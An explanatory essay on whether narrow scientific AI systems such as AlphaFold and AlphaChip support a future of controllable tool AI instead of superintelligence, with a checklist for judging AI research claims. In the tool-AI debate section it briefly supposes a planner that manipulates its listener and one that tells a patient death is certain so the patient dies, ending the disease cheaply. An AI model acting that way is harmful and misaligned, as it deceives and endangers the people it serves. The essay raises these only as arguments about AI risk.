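# Domain-specific AI breakthroughs in science as evidence for a future built on AI tools

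## What the argument for AI tools claims

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that people direct and can control, and that does not pursue open-ended goals on its own. Its advocates argue that it could provide most of what people hope to get from AI, including cures for diseases. They therefore see no need to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

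Advocates of AI tools draw their evidence largely from science, and their usual examples are four systems from Google DeepMind. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. GNoME proposes new crystals that should be stable. GraphCast forecasts global weather up to ten days ahead. AlphaDev found faster routines for sorting short lists. None of these systems can hold a conversation, and none starts further work on its own when its task ends.

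People have argued for AI tools since about 2011, and they have not all argued for the same thing.

### Some terms

Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that an ordinary program is a list of instructions for doing a task, while an AI system learns how to do the task from data or experience. Nearly all current AI runs on neural networks, which are mathematical structures whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The biggest networks have billions or trillions of them. To train a network, a computer runs it on examples, scores the output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats. AlphaFold was trained on about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over thirty to forty years, according to *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

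Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and score, without needing worked examples. The system makes moves, a score records how well they turned out, and training makes the better moves more likely. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, described an example in April 2026 on Cleo Abram's interview programme Huge Conversations. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero started with only the rules and moved at random. It played 100,000 games against itself, and DeepMind trained a second version on the results. That version then played too, and after sixteen or seventeen rounds the program was better than the world champion. AlphaDev is a descendant of AlphaZero.

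A language model is a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Text covers nearly every subject, so one model can translate, write software and answer questions about tax law without separate training for each. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on language models. Letting a language model search the web, run programs and act on the results turns it into a general agent, a system that can take on many kinds of task and carry out long sequences of actions by itself. A narrow system does one kind of task, and its makers would have to retrain it for another.

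The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) also appears in much of the literature. Hassabis defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Superintelligence refers to a system more capable than that.

### How the argument developed

The idea of tool AI is older than any of the four systems. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces it to a 2011 exchange between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. GiveWell was then evaluating the Singularity Institute, a small research group that hoped to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals would make it safe to release. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute. One of his reasons, reposted by a forum member as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*,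 was that the institute assumed a powerful AI would have to be an agent.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky split such programs into two steps. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D. A tool then reports, in a form people can use, what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well. An agent instead carries out A. Karnofsky reasoned that programmers can separate the two steps in practically all modern software, so they can replace the execution with a report. A program like that has no reason to trick anyone, because it is not trying to bring anything about.

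The argument doesn't require the program to be narrow. Karnofsky was defending a "tool-AGI", a generally intelligent system that only reports its results. AlphaFold is weak evidence for that proposal because it can only predict protein structures, so it would be fairly harmless even if it also acted on its results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had argued earlier, in a passage Karnofsky quoted, that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky pointed out that Google Maps uses an approximate search because it can't score every possible route. A general problem-solver would have to search far more cleverly, perhaps by inventing its own methods. Most of the hard parts are therefore hidden in step one, which requires understanding what the user wants, predicting the world, and finding a good plan among far too many to list.

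The reporting step also has problems. If a planner reports that a certain DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer, people cannot work out for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. They must take the answer on faith or demand plans they can understand, and a program that selects its explanations for their effect on the listener is already doing more than reporting. In one example from the discussion, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program tells the patient that death is near and certain, and the patient despairs and dies, which ends the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also denied that software is tool-like by nature. A car's stability control acts without the driver's permission, and a trading program places orders within microseconds without anyone's approval.

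The protein example has held up only in part. AlphaFold does give people structures they could not have derived, but a laboratory can check them by experiment. AlphaFold made its name in a comparison of that kind, the 2020 round of the CASP contest. Randolph explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that CASP is a blind test in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have found but not yet released. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against plans, which people often cannot test without carrying them out. It is much weaker against single answers to well-posed questions, and later versions of the tool argument rely on systems that give such answers.

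In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) made a different argument against the agent assumption. Drexler objected that studies of superintelligence kept treating AI as a mind inside a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. Real AI systems come out of research and development and perform tasks, so Drexler proposed thinking of them as a growing range of services. Drexler's workshop slides from the same month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), outline the reasoning. Research and development consists of tasks, so AI can automate it, which leads to recursively improving technology and eventually to services for everything people do and more. Agents still have a place, but progress does not depend on them. They are only "a class of service-providing products", a phrase of Drexler's quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive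 AI Services*.

Opponents of superintelligence should be careful with this picture. Drexler's slides describe the framework as mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive, and they count the automated development of new services as already being general intelligence. Drexler's world might contain no single superintelligent agent and still have superhuman ability at every task, with much of the improvement automated, which is very different from a world of specialized tools like AlphaFold.

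In 2023, amid calls for a moratorium on AGI, Karl von Wendt argued for a future built on many narrow AIs like AlphaFold. Such an AI does not need a model of the world that includes itself, von Wendt reasoned, so it will never come to seek power or protect itself as a means to some other end. Von Wendt rated its value to humanity well above that of language models, and thought that many specialised systems, working with one another and with people, could achieve almost anything. Von Wendt conceded that a network of narrow systems would be far less capable than one self-improving AGI, that it might cost more to build, and that its parts might together form something AGI-like that nobody intended. Von Wendt accepted these drawbacks because the comparison was with an AGI that nobody knows how to control, not with AGI at its best.

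Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, turned the idea into a programme in *Keep the Future Human*. The essay describes AGI by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre sees the danger in systems that are high in all three, and classes the rest as tool AI. The ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, gives examples. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but has little generality or capability. A small language model is general but weak. DeepMind's Go player AlphaGo is capable, narrow and very controllable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and would take major efforts to manage. Aguirre acknowledges that tools can be dangerous too, as a chainsaw is.

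In this argument, an AI system is "controllable" only if people make the key decisions themselves. Wherever the system acts alone, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do, state the probability of failure, and justify that figure. Aguirre hopes mathematical proof can supply such guarantees, but noted in 2025 that it could do so only for quite short programs and simple properties.

In the same chapter, Aguirre argues that AI tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". Aguirre's reasons are that people have barely begun to exploit the AI they have, that some of the most capable systems are already narrow, and that human experts can supply what those systems lack. Human nuclear physicists, for example, make an AI nuclear physicist unnecessary. Cures will take longer this way, which Aguirre admits is "a real cost".

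As a fallback, the chapter argues that even if AGI has some enormous benefit that tools cannot provide, humanity can wait until it knows how to build AGI safely. Almost everyone would still enjoy the benefit, whereas rushing could end everything. This fallback is important because it means the case against building AGI no longer depends on tools being good enough. If tools fall short, people only lose more by waiting. That loss is not small for people with a fatal disease, and the chapter gives no figure for the delay.

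In August 2025 the Foresight Institute published a scenario of how such a future might come about. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, including Aguirre, and they define tool AI as powerful but controllable systems with limited agency. Nearly every expert they interviewed preferred this future, at least for the near term. When a reader pointed out that a ban on AI agents had received only one of 39 votes in an informal forum survey, a member of the project replied that the experts saw tools mostly as an interim solution and might have reacted very differently to the idea of being locked in forever. The scenario spells out what would have to be true for this future to happen, but it isn't evidence that it can happen, because Petrini and Erkers built it to be plausible.

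The best-known endorsement, though a partial one, comes from Hassabis, whose laboratory built the examples. He told The Guardian in 2025 that he would rather have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) covered the interview that August. When Abram read the words back to him on Huge Conversations in April 2026, Hassabis described the plan behind them. Scientists would have approached AGI slowly, in a joint effort like the particle physics laboratory CERN, taking perhaps a decade or two longer, while narrow systems like AlphaFold brought cures, new materials and new energy sources. He said this didn't happen because technology is unpredictable, as language proved much easier for AI than researchers had expected and ChatGPT went viral, surprising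 its own makers. Hassabis sees the fierce commercial race and the rivalry between the United States and China as the downside, but he also sees gains, such as faster progress and testing by millions of users.

In that plan, the narrow systems are for the time "while we're building AGI". Hassabis has never offered them as a replacement for it. He told his colleague James Manyika that DeepMind continues to "relentlessly push forward" toward AGI, which he wants mainly for science, to answer questions such as what time and gravity are. In August 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave him the new post of chief scientist, devoted to AGI, with some time for the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, according to Enikos' *Google* (2026), a Greek news report. At about the same time, news came out that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. Randolph found that scientists were not alarmed.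 John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said that DeepMind had picked a problem with a clean test of success and had succeeded. The break-up therefore doesn't count against AlphaFold, though it does show that the company that made all four systems now wants its people working on AGI.

### Where the four systems stand

The four systems are similar on Aguirre's three properties. Each is highly capable at one task, but none is general. Forecasting rain, for example, would require building and training a different system from AlphaFold. AlphaFold, GNoME and GraphCast also have almost no autonomy. In Karnofsky's terms, they report rather than execute. They compute an output from an input, and a biologist, chemist or forecaster decides what to do with it.

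AlphaDev can cause confusion because its makers call it an agent, which in reinforcement learning means whatever chooses the moves. AlphaDev plays a single-player game in which its moves are low-level computer instructions, and its score depends on whether the resulting program sorts correctly and how fast it runs. It has no moves outside the game, and human engineers decided whether to use what it found. AlphaGo was an agent in the same sense, and Aguirre classes it as very controllable.

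All four are therefore one narrow kind of tool AI, with high capability but little generality or autonomy. Aguirre's definition of tool AI is much wider. It includes general question-answering systems that never act, and composite systems that are highly general as a whole but remain under strict human control. A perfect record for AlphaFold and GraphCast would not show whether these more general systems are safe or how well they work.

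### Three claims

The argument from these systems to a future without superintelligence rests on three claims. The existence claim is that a narrow system can make a major scientific advance. The sufficiency claim is that narrow systems can cover most of what science needs. The stability claim is that a society could keep relying on such tools without building superintelligence. A person can accept one claim without the others. Hassabis, for example, clearly accepts the existence claim but still wants AGI.

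One sound case is enough to show that domain-specific AI breakthroughs exist. The evidence for such a case is a test against answers that were unavailable to both the system and its makers, a comparison with the best method already in use, and some sign that researchers can do things they could not do before. The third is needed because a system can set a record without changing much in its field. If most of GNoME's crystals turned out to be useless, AlphaFold would still support the claim. Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, but he also lists open problems, including how proteins change shape as they work and how molecules bind to them.

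It is far harder to show that AI tools are sufficient. Four celebrated successes are weak evidence for this, because failures get little publicity. DeepMind also picked these problems to suit its methods. Hassabis told Manyika that the laboratory looks for problems with a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to optimise, and that "a lot of problems fit that description". Only a survey of problems could show how many do, and whether they include the most important ones.

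Two other kinds of evidence bear on sufficiency. The first is whether speeding up one step speeds up the research as a whole or only moves the delay to the next bottleneck. Hassabis told Abram that developing a drug takes about ten years on average and about nine in ten candidates fail in clinical trials, and finding a protein's structure is a small part of that work. More than five years after AlphaFold's success at CASP, he was still hoping that it would help produce dozens of drugs within a few years. The second kind of evidence is a direct comparison with general agents. If agents keep solving important problems for which nobody can build a narrow system, then narrow systems are not sufficient, however good they are at their own tasks. Hybrid systems, which put a general language model inside a fixed search procedure, complicate this comparison because advocates of tools and advocates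 of general AI can both claim the successes of these systems.

Whether a future built on AI tools would be stable depends on how people and institutions behave, which no laboratory result can settle. The relevant evidence includes what companies earn by letting AI act unsupervised, how easily a user can turn a tool into an agent, whether governments could detect a breach of an agreed limit, and how long earlier restraints on technology held. In 2012, Karnofsky considered the objection that developers would build agents in a race for power, and answered that the remedy was security against the people who would launch them. Stability also depends greatly on how long the world would have to stay with tools. Staying with them for the ten or twenty years that Hassabis had in mind, while researchers learn to control something stronger, would require much less of governments and companies than staying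 with them permanently.

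## How to check a claim that AI has made a scientific advance

Seven questions help a reader judge whether a celebrated result is sound enough to support the existence claim. The reader can answer the first by comparing the paper with the press release, but the last two may take years to settle.

1. What exactly did the researchers claim? A usable claim names the task, the measure, the rival method and the conditions. Failure shows when the publicity is broader than the paper, for instance when "comparable to experts" turns into "better than experts".
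2. Was the test blind, as it is in the CASP contest? If researchers can see the answers, they can keep adjusting a system until it does well on the cases they know. Failure shows as a score that drops on new cases.
3. Did the test answers leak into training? If a hospital puts one patient's scans in both the training set and the test set, a program can score well just by recognising the patient. Failure shows when someone removes the overlap and the advantage disappears.
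4. Was the baseline, meaning the existing method used for comparison, the best available? It should also get as much time and computing power as the new system. Failure shows as an outdated rival, or a good one that the researchers ran badly.
5. Does the measured quantity matter? Researchers often optimise a quick substitute, called a proxy, because the real outcome is slow or expensive to measure. Failure shows when the proxy improves and the outcome doesn't.
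6. Have outsiders reproduced the result? Failure often looks like silence: the data stay private, part of the code is missing, and years pass without an independent success.
7. Does anyone use it? The best evidence comes from users who had other options and would lose money or time by choosing badly. Failure shows when only the makers use the system, or when users go back to the old method.

Some of these failures are more serious than others. Leakage or a weak baseline can completely invalidate a headline result, but a lack of users may only mean that the result is new.

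### How often published claims fail

Leakage is common. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected 20 earlier reviews that found errors in research using machine learning. The reviews covered 17 fields, from radiology to computer security, and the errors affected 329 papers. The survey only included fields where somebody had already found problems, so this figure can't be used as a failure rate. Some of the reviews also reported how many papers they checked. They found errors, not all of them leakage, in 62 of 62 papers in radiology, 23 of 41 in genomics and 11 of 58 in software engineering.

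Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of those claims failed because of leakage, and the complex models were hardly any better. Even a careful reader could not have found any of the errors without the code and data.

We have a measured rate of weak baselines for only one area, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every paper in this area that compared the speed of its method with that of a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard method. In 60 of those 76 (79%), the baseline was weak, meaning that the two methods ran at different accuracies or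 that the standard method was much slower than the best one for that equation. Where McGreivy and Hakim were unsure, they did not count the baseline as weak.

They then reran ten of the comparisons against stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. Two systems with a reported 1,000-fold speed-up turned out to be only about 7 times faster. Papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains, so a very large reported gain is a reason to check the comparison more carefully.

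Researchers also rarely publish negative results. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, McGreivy and Hakim found 220 with only positive results and none with only negative results. Their survey left out weather forecasting, so the 79% figure does not apply to GraphCast.

### How a hundredfold speed-up shrinks

A made-up example shows why speed should be compared at equal accuracy. A standard solver simulates a flow on a two-dimensional grid in 100 seconds, with an error of 0.1%. A neural network does it in 1 second, and its makers announce a 100-fold speed-up, but its error is 0.4%, four times as large.

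But the solver can also trade accuracy for speed. If its user doubles the spacing between grid points, the grid has a quarter as many points, and the solver can use time steps twice as long. The run then takes an eighth as long, or 12.5 seconds. With a common type of solver, doubling the spacing quadruples the error to 0.4%. The network is therefore 12.5 times faster at equal accuracy.

More generally, if the network's error is *r* times the solver's, the user can widen the spacing by a factor of √*r*, which divides the running time by *r*^1.5, so the fair speed-up is 100 / *r*^1.5.

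| Network's error | Solver's time at that error | Fair speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 seconds | 100 times |
| 0.4% | 12.5 seconds | 12.5 times |
| 1.6% | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 times |
| 2.2% | 1 second | none |

A better solver would shrink the gain further. One that is five times faster at 0.4% error would take 2.5 seconds, so the network would be only 2.5 times faster. Training also takes time. If the training data came from 1,000 runs of the original solver, generating it took 100,000 seconds. The network would save 1.5 seconds per run against the better solver, so it would have to run about 67,000 times to make up that time.

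### AlphaChip, a claim still in dispute

AlphaChip is Google's reinforcement-learning system for laying out computer chips. Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. One block can contain a few hundred large components called macros, mostly memory, and millions of tiny logic gates. AlphaChip places the macros one by one on a grid and receives a score for the finished layout. Other software then places the gates.

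*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., *Nature*, 2021) claimed that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The main evidence was a comparison with human layouts on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). AlphaChip's wires ranged from 0.3% longer to 6% shorter. Its worst single timing violation was smaller on all five blocks, but the total of all timing violations was larger on three, so "all key metrics" was too strong. The six hours also exclude 48 hours of pre-training on 20 other blocks, which the paper reported separately.

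The publicity made stronger claims over time. Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* announced layouts that "outperform or match" human ones, which is close to what the paper claims. In 2024, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* called the layouts "superhuman". Its evidence was a chart of average wire lengths on later TPUs, and wire length is only one of the measures in the paper. AlphaChip's publicity therefore fails the first check, though the paper nearly passes it.

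A chip layout has no hidden right answer to test against, so the closest thing to a blind test is to have experts judge layouts without knowing who or what made them. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes an internal Google study from May 2020 that did this. Engineers ranked unlabelled layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip had the best layout most often, followed by human experts and then two commercial programs. It beat one program 13 to 4 and the other 15 to 1, with the rest tied. This is the strongest evidence in AlphaChip's favour, but outsiders cannot check it because the blocks are secret.

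The secrecy also leaves open whether there was leakage. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, suspects that AlphaChip was trained on blocks very similar to the test blocks. Goldie and colleagues deny it and point out that Markov has no evidence. Leakage would matter less here than in a prediction task, because the quality of a layout doesn't depend on how the system produced it. It would undermine only the claim that AlphaChip does well on chips unlike those it was trained on.

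Most of the dispute is about baselines. Those in the 2021 paper included RePlAce, an academic program, and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaChip on public designs and found that older methods generally did better. Andrew Kahng had helped write RePlAce and so had a stake in the result, but had also welcomed AlphaChip in a comment published alongside the original paper, as The Stack reported. Kahng later retracted the comment.

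Markov combined the replication with an unpublished study by a second team at Google and concluded that AlphaChip was worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. Goldie and colleagues objected that Markov had not disclosed that he helped write the unpublished study, and that he worked for a company that sells competing software. They also argued that the replication had not tested AlphaChip properly. In response, Cheng and colleagues reran their tests, and a journal accepted the new version in December 2025.

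| Objection from Goldie and colleagues | What Cheng and colleagues did in the new version |
|---|---|
| AlphaChip had no pre-training | Used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024 |
| It had 26 processes collecting experience, not 512, and 8 graphics processors, not 16 | Used 256 processes and kept 8 graphics processors, a set-up Google researchers had recommended |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the number of training rounds suggested in Google's instructions |
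| The test chips used old manufacturing processes | Added designs for a modern 7-nanometre process |

The conclusion stayed the same. In seven of nine test cases, annealing gave shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip, though AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations in six of the nine. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. On one processor design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900, and the Cadence program fewer than three.

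AlphaChip still had less computing power than in 2021. But Cheng and colleagues cite Google's finding that extra collecting processes speed up training but don't improve the layouts. Their AlphaChip runs also scored better than Google's published reference run on the one test block Google has made public, which suggests they used the system correctly. AlphaChip therefore fails the baseline check on public designs, though the question is unresolved for Google's private blocks.

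The measures in the 2021 paper are fairly good, because they include timing, power and area as well as wire length. The weakness is that AlphaChip trains on a quick proxy made up of wire length, congestion and density, because a full evaluation of a layout can take up to 72 hours and training needs tens of thousands of scores. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 layouts by this proxy and by measures of their final quality. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length and 0.32 for power, but only 0.05 for the worst timing violation and 0.09 for the total timing violation. All 30 were good layouts of a single design, which may make the agreement look weaker than it is. Goldie and colleagues had already responded to similar figures in the earlier version, saying that proxies in machine learning are often only weakly related to the real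 goal. Quality also depends on things the proxy leaves out, such as power delivery, according to *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026).

AlphaChip has not passed the reproduction check. Another Google team repeated the results while preparing the code for release, but as of November 2025 Cheng and colleagues knew of no outsiders who had published a successful reproduction. *Nature* put a warning on the paper in September 2023 and had it reviewed again. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the original researchers. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor's letter saying there was "little that actually needs correcting", and say the journal found no merit in Markov's allegations of misconduct. Markov answered that the addendum resolved none of the main concerns and added results for just one more secret block. The journal's decision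 counts in the researchers' favour, but it did not give outsiders the blocks they would need to repeat the test.

The evidence for AlphaChip is much stronger when it comes to use. By Google's count, 10 of its layouts went into the TPU v5e, 15 into the v5p and 25 into the next generation, Trillium. Seven more went into Google's Axion processor, and the chip company MediaTek has built on the method. Markov suggests that Google may be using its own product out of loyalty, on blocks that don't affect a chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust the layouts. Growing use over three generations is good evidence that the layouts work, but it doesn't show that they are better than what annealing or the Cadence program would produce for the same blocks. Google has not published that comparison.

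## Testing AlphaFold's predictions against experiments

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, such as transporting oxygen in the blood, speeding up chemical reactions and passing signals through cell membranes. A cell builds each protein as a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. A typical chain has a few hundred of these amino acids, called residues. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Shape also matters for drug design, because many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein's surface.

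A protein's sequence is much easier to find than its shape. Nielsen (2023) writes in *How is AI impacting science?* that reading a sequence costs no more than cents, while finding the shape of a single protein routinely takes months. Most laboratories use X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it, calculate a map of where its electrons are, and build a model of the atoms that fits the map. They can also image frozen molecules with an electron microscope, or study proteins in solution by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the announcement of the system's success at CASP, reported about 170,000 structures in the public Protein Data Bank, compared with 180 million known sequences.

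In his 1972 Nobel lecture, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure. If so, a computer could in principle work out the structure from the sequence. But Cyrus Levinthal had estimated in 1969 that a typical protein could take up 10^300 different shapes, far too many to try one by one. Real proteins fold anyway, some within milliseconds. The "protein folding problem" can therefore mean either predicting which shape a chain ends up in or explaining how it gets there.

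### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, the version that entered the 2020 contest, needs only a protein's amino acid sequence from its user. Search programs look through databases of billions of sequences for related proteins, such as the same protein in other species. They arrange the sequences in a multiple sequence alignment, which puts matching amino acids in the same column. AlphaFold can also use the structures of related proteins if laboratories have already determined them.

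The alignment is useful because it contains hints about which residues touch. Suppose residue 20 has a positive charge and residue 95 a negative one, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. A mutation that makes residue 20 negative would weaken the protein, but a second mutation that makes residue 95 positive would repair it. Over millions of years, the two residues' columns in the alignment will tend to change together, even though the residues are far apart along the chain.

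Long before AlphaFold, scientists had the idea of inferring which residues touch from which ones change together. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain that this worked badly for years because residues can also change together without touching. From about 2010, statistical methods got better results by considering all pairs of residues at once, and from 2017 neural networks improved on those methods.

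*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network uses the alignment. Its first part, the Evoformer, works on two tables of numbers. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues, describing how the two are related in space. Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks updates both tables. Patterns in the alignment change the pair table, which in turn changes which parts of the alignment get the most weight.

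The Evoformer also updates the pair table using groups of three residues, because the distances between them must fit together in three-dimensional space. If residue A is 5 angstroms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from residue B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 Å apart. The network learns to use such constraints during training.

The second part, the structure module, turns the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module repeatedly moves and turns them. Neighbours in the chain may separate as they move, which lets the module adjust every part of the protein at once. The module also predicts the angles of the side chains, the parts of the residues that stick out from the protein's backbone and differ between amino acids. A final step corrects unrealistic bonds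 but does not make the structure more accurate.

AlphaFold puts its output back through the whole network several times, a process Jumper and colleagues call recycling. They trained extra structure modules to show what shape the network had reached after each block. The network found the right shape for one bacterial protein within the first few blocks, but it kept rearranging the structure of ORF8, a small coronavirus protein, almost to the end.

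Along with the structure, AlphaFold gives two kinds of confidence score:

- **pLDDT** rates each residue from 0 to 100. It estimates how well the distances between that residue and its neighbours will match an experimental structure. Scores above 90 count as very high confidence, and scores below 70 as low.
- **PAE**, or predicted aligned error, covers pairs of residues. If someone lined up the predicted and true structures at residue X, how many angstroms out of place would residue Y be? A low PAE between two parts of a protein means that AlphaFold is confident about how they are arranged relative to each other.

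DeepMind trained the network on structures released by 30 April 2018, two years before the contest. It trained the network to place atoms close to their true positions and to fill in hidden parts of the alignment. Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and real structures. Training one network took about 11 days on 128 processor cores.

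### The 2020 blind test

Moult and other scientists started CASP in 1994 because researchers kept announcing progress that did not show up in practice. Lupas and colleagues write that some of the apparent successes may have been predictions of structures the researchers already knew. In CASP, teams predict structures they have not seen, and the independent assessors who score the entries see only a number for each team.

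The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one and finds the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. The GDT score is the average of those four percentages. If 60% of residues are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all within 8 Å, the score is 82.5. Lupas and colleagues, who were assessors in 2020, say that a score of about 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data. Moult's informal threshold for competing with experiments is about 90.

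AlphaFold 2's median score in CASP14, the 2020 round, was 92.4. Its median on the hardest proteins, those without known relatives to use as templates, was 87.0. The best predictions for such proteins had scored around 40 before 2018 and just over 60 in 2018.

Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each protein, which makes every method look better. DeepMind's announcement gave an average error of about 1.6 Å. AlphaFold's lead is too large to depend on the choice of measure. It scored 244.0 points in the contest's overall ranking, and the second-placed Baker group scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

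The results were so good that one assessor said the unnamed team had either nearly solved the folding problem or "cheated somehow". Lupas's group could check, because it had spent almost ten years unable to turn its X-ray data on a membrane protein into a structure. X-ray measurements lack part of the information needed to make a map, and researchers often fill the gap with a model that is already close to the right answer. AlphaFold's prediction was close enough, and the group quickly solved the structure. The other teams' best predictions had the right overall shape but too many local errors. AlphaFold's success here is unusually strong evidence because nobody had an answer that could have leaked.

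To check whether AlphaFold was accurate only on proteins similar to those in its training data, Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 newer protein chains, after removing those that closely resembled training structures. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å, so the predictions were less accurate than at CASP but still very accurate.

OpenFold, a near-copy of AlphaFold that outsiders built later, did too well after training on less data to have only memorised shapes. Nielsen reports that with 95% of the known broad types of protein shape removed from its training set, it still did about as well as the first AlphaFold, which had won CASP in 2018. When trained on 10,000 random structures, it nearly matched the version trained on the full set.

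### How accurate the confident parts are

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared 102 predictions with electron density maps from crystallography. They made the maps without using the published model of each protein, so that they could use the map to tell which was wrong when the prediction and the published model disagreed. They used AlphaFold's predictions to make the maps, though, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

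The published models still fit the maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. Many predictions were slightly bent or had whole sections in the wrong place. Correcting these errors by computer raised the predictions' average only to 0.67.

Two crystals of the same protein give slightly different structures, because the molecules pack differently. Terwilliger and colleagues used such pairs to judge how much disagreement is normal.

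| AlphaFold's confidence (pLDDT) | Median backbone error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| *Same protein in two different crystals* | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The scores are clearly informative, but one in ten "very high confidence" residues is badly misplaced. The error rates for the lower confidence bands are less certain, because 86% of the residues in the study scored above 90.

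Side chains often matter to chemists because they line the pockets where drugs bind. Among residues scoring 70 or more, 20% of side chains had a clearly different position from the published model, and 7% were definitely incompatible with the map. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold also got 7% of functionally important residues definitely wrong (53 of the 733 that the original researchers had named in their papers).

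Experiments have errors too, especially NMR, which gives less precise structures than crystallography does with good crystals. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* examines three CASP14 proteins with NMR data. For two of them, AlphaFold's predictions fitted the data as well as or better than the structures the laboratories had determined from it. The laboratory's structure was better for the third protein, which moves around a great deal.

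### Proteins without one fixed shape

Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that, after decades of laboratory work, experimental structures covered 17% of the residues in human proteins. AlphaFold has predictions for nearly all human proteins, but Terwilliger and colleagues note that only 36% of the residues have confidence scores above 90 out of 100. Another 42% score below 70.

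Many of the low-scoring residues probably belong to disordered regions, stretches of protein that never settle into a fixed shape. Experiments would often show no definite structure there either, so a low score can be useful to a biologist, although it can also just mean that AlphaFold has failed. A common reason for failure is a lack of related sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences.

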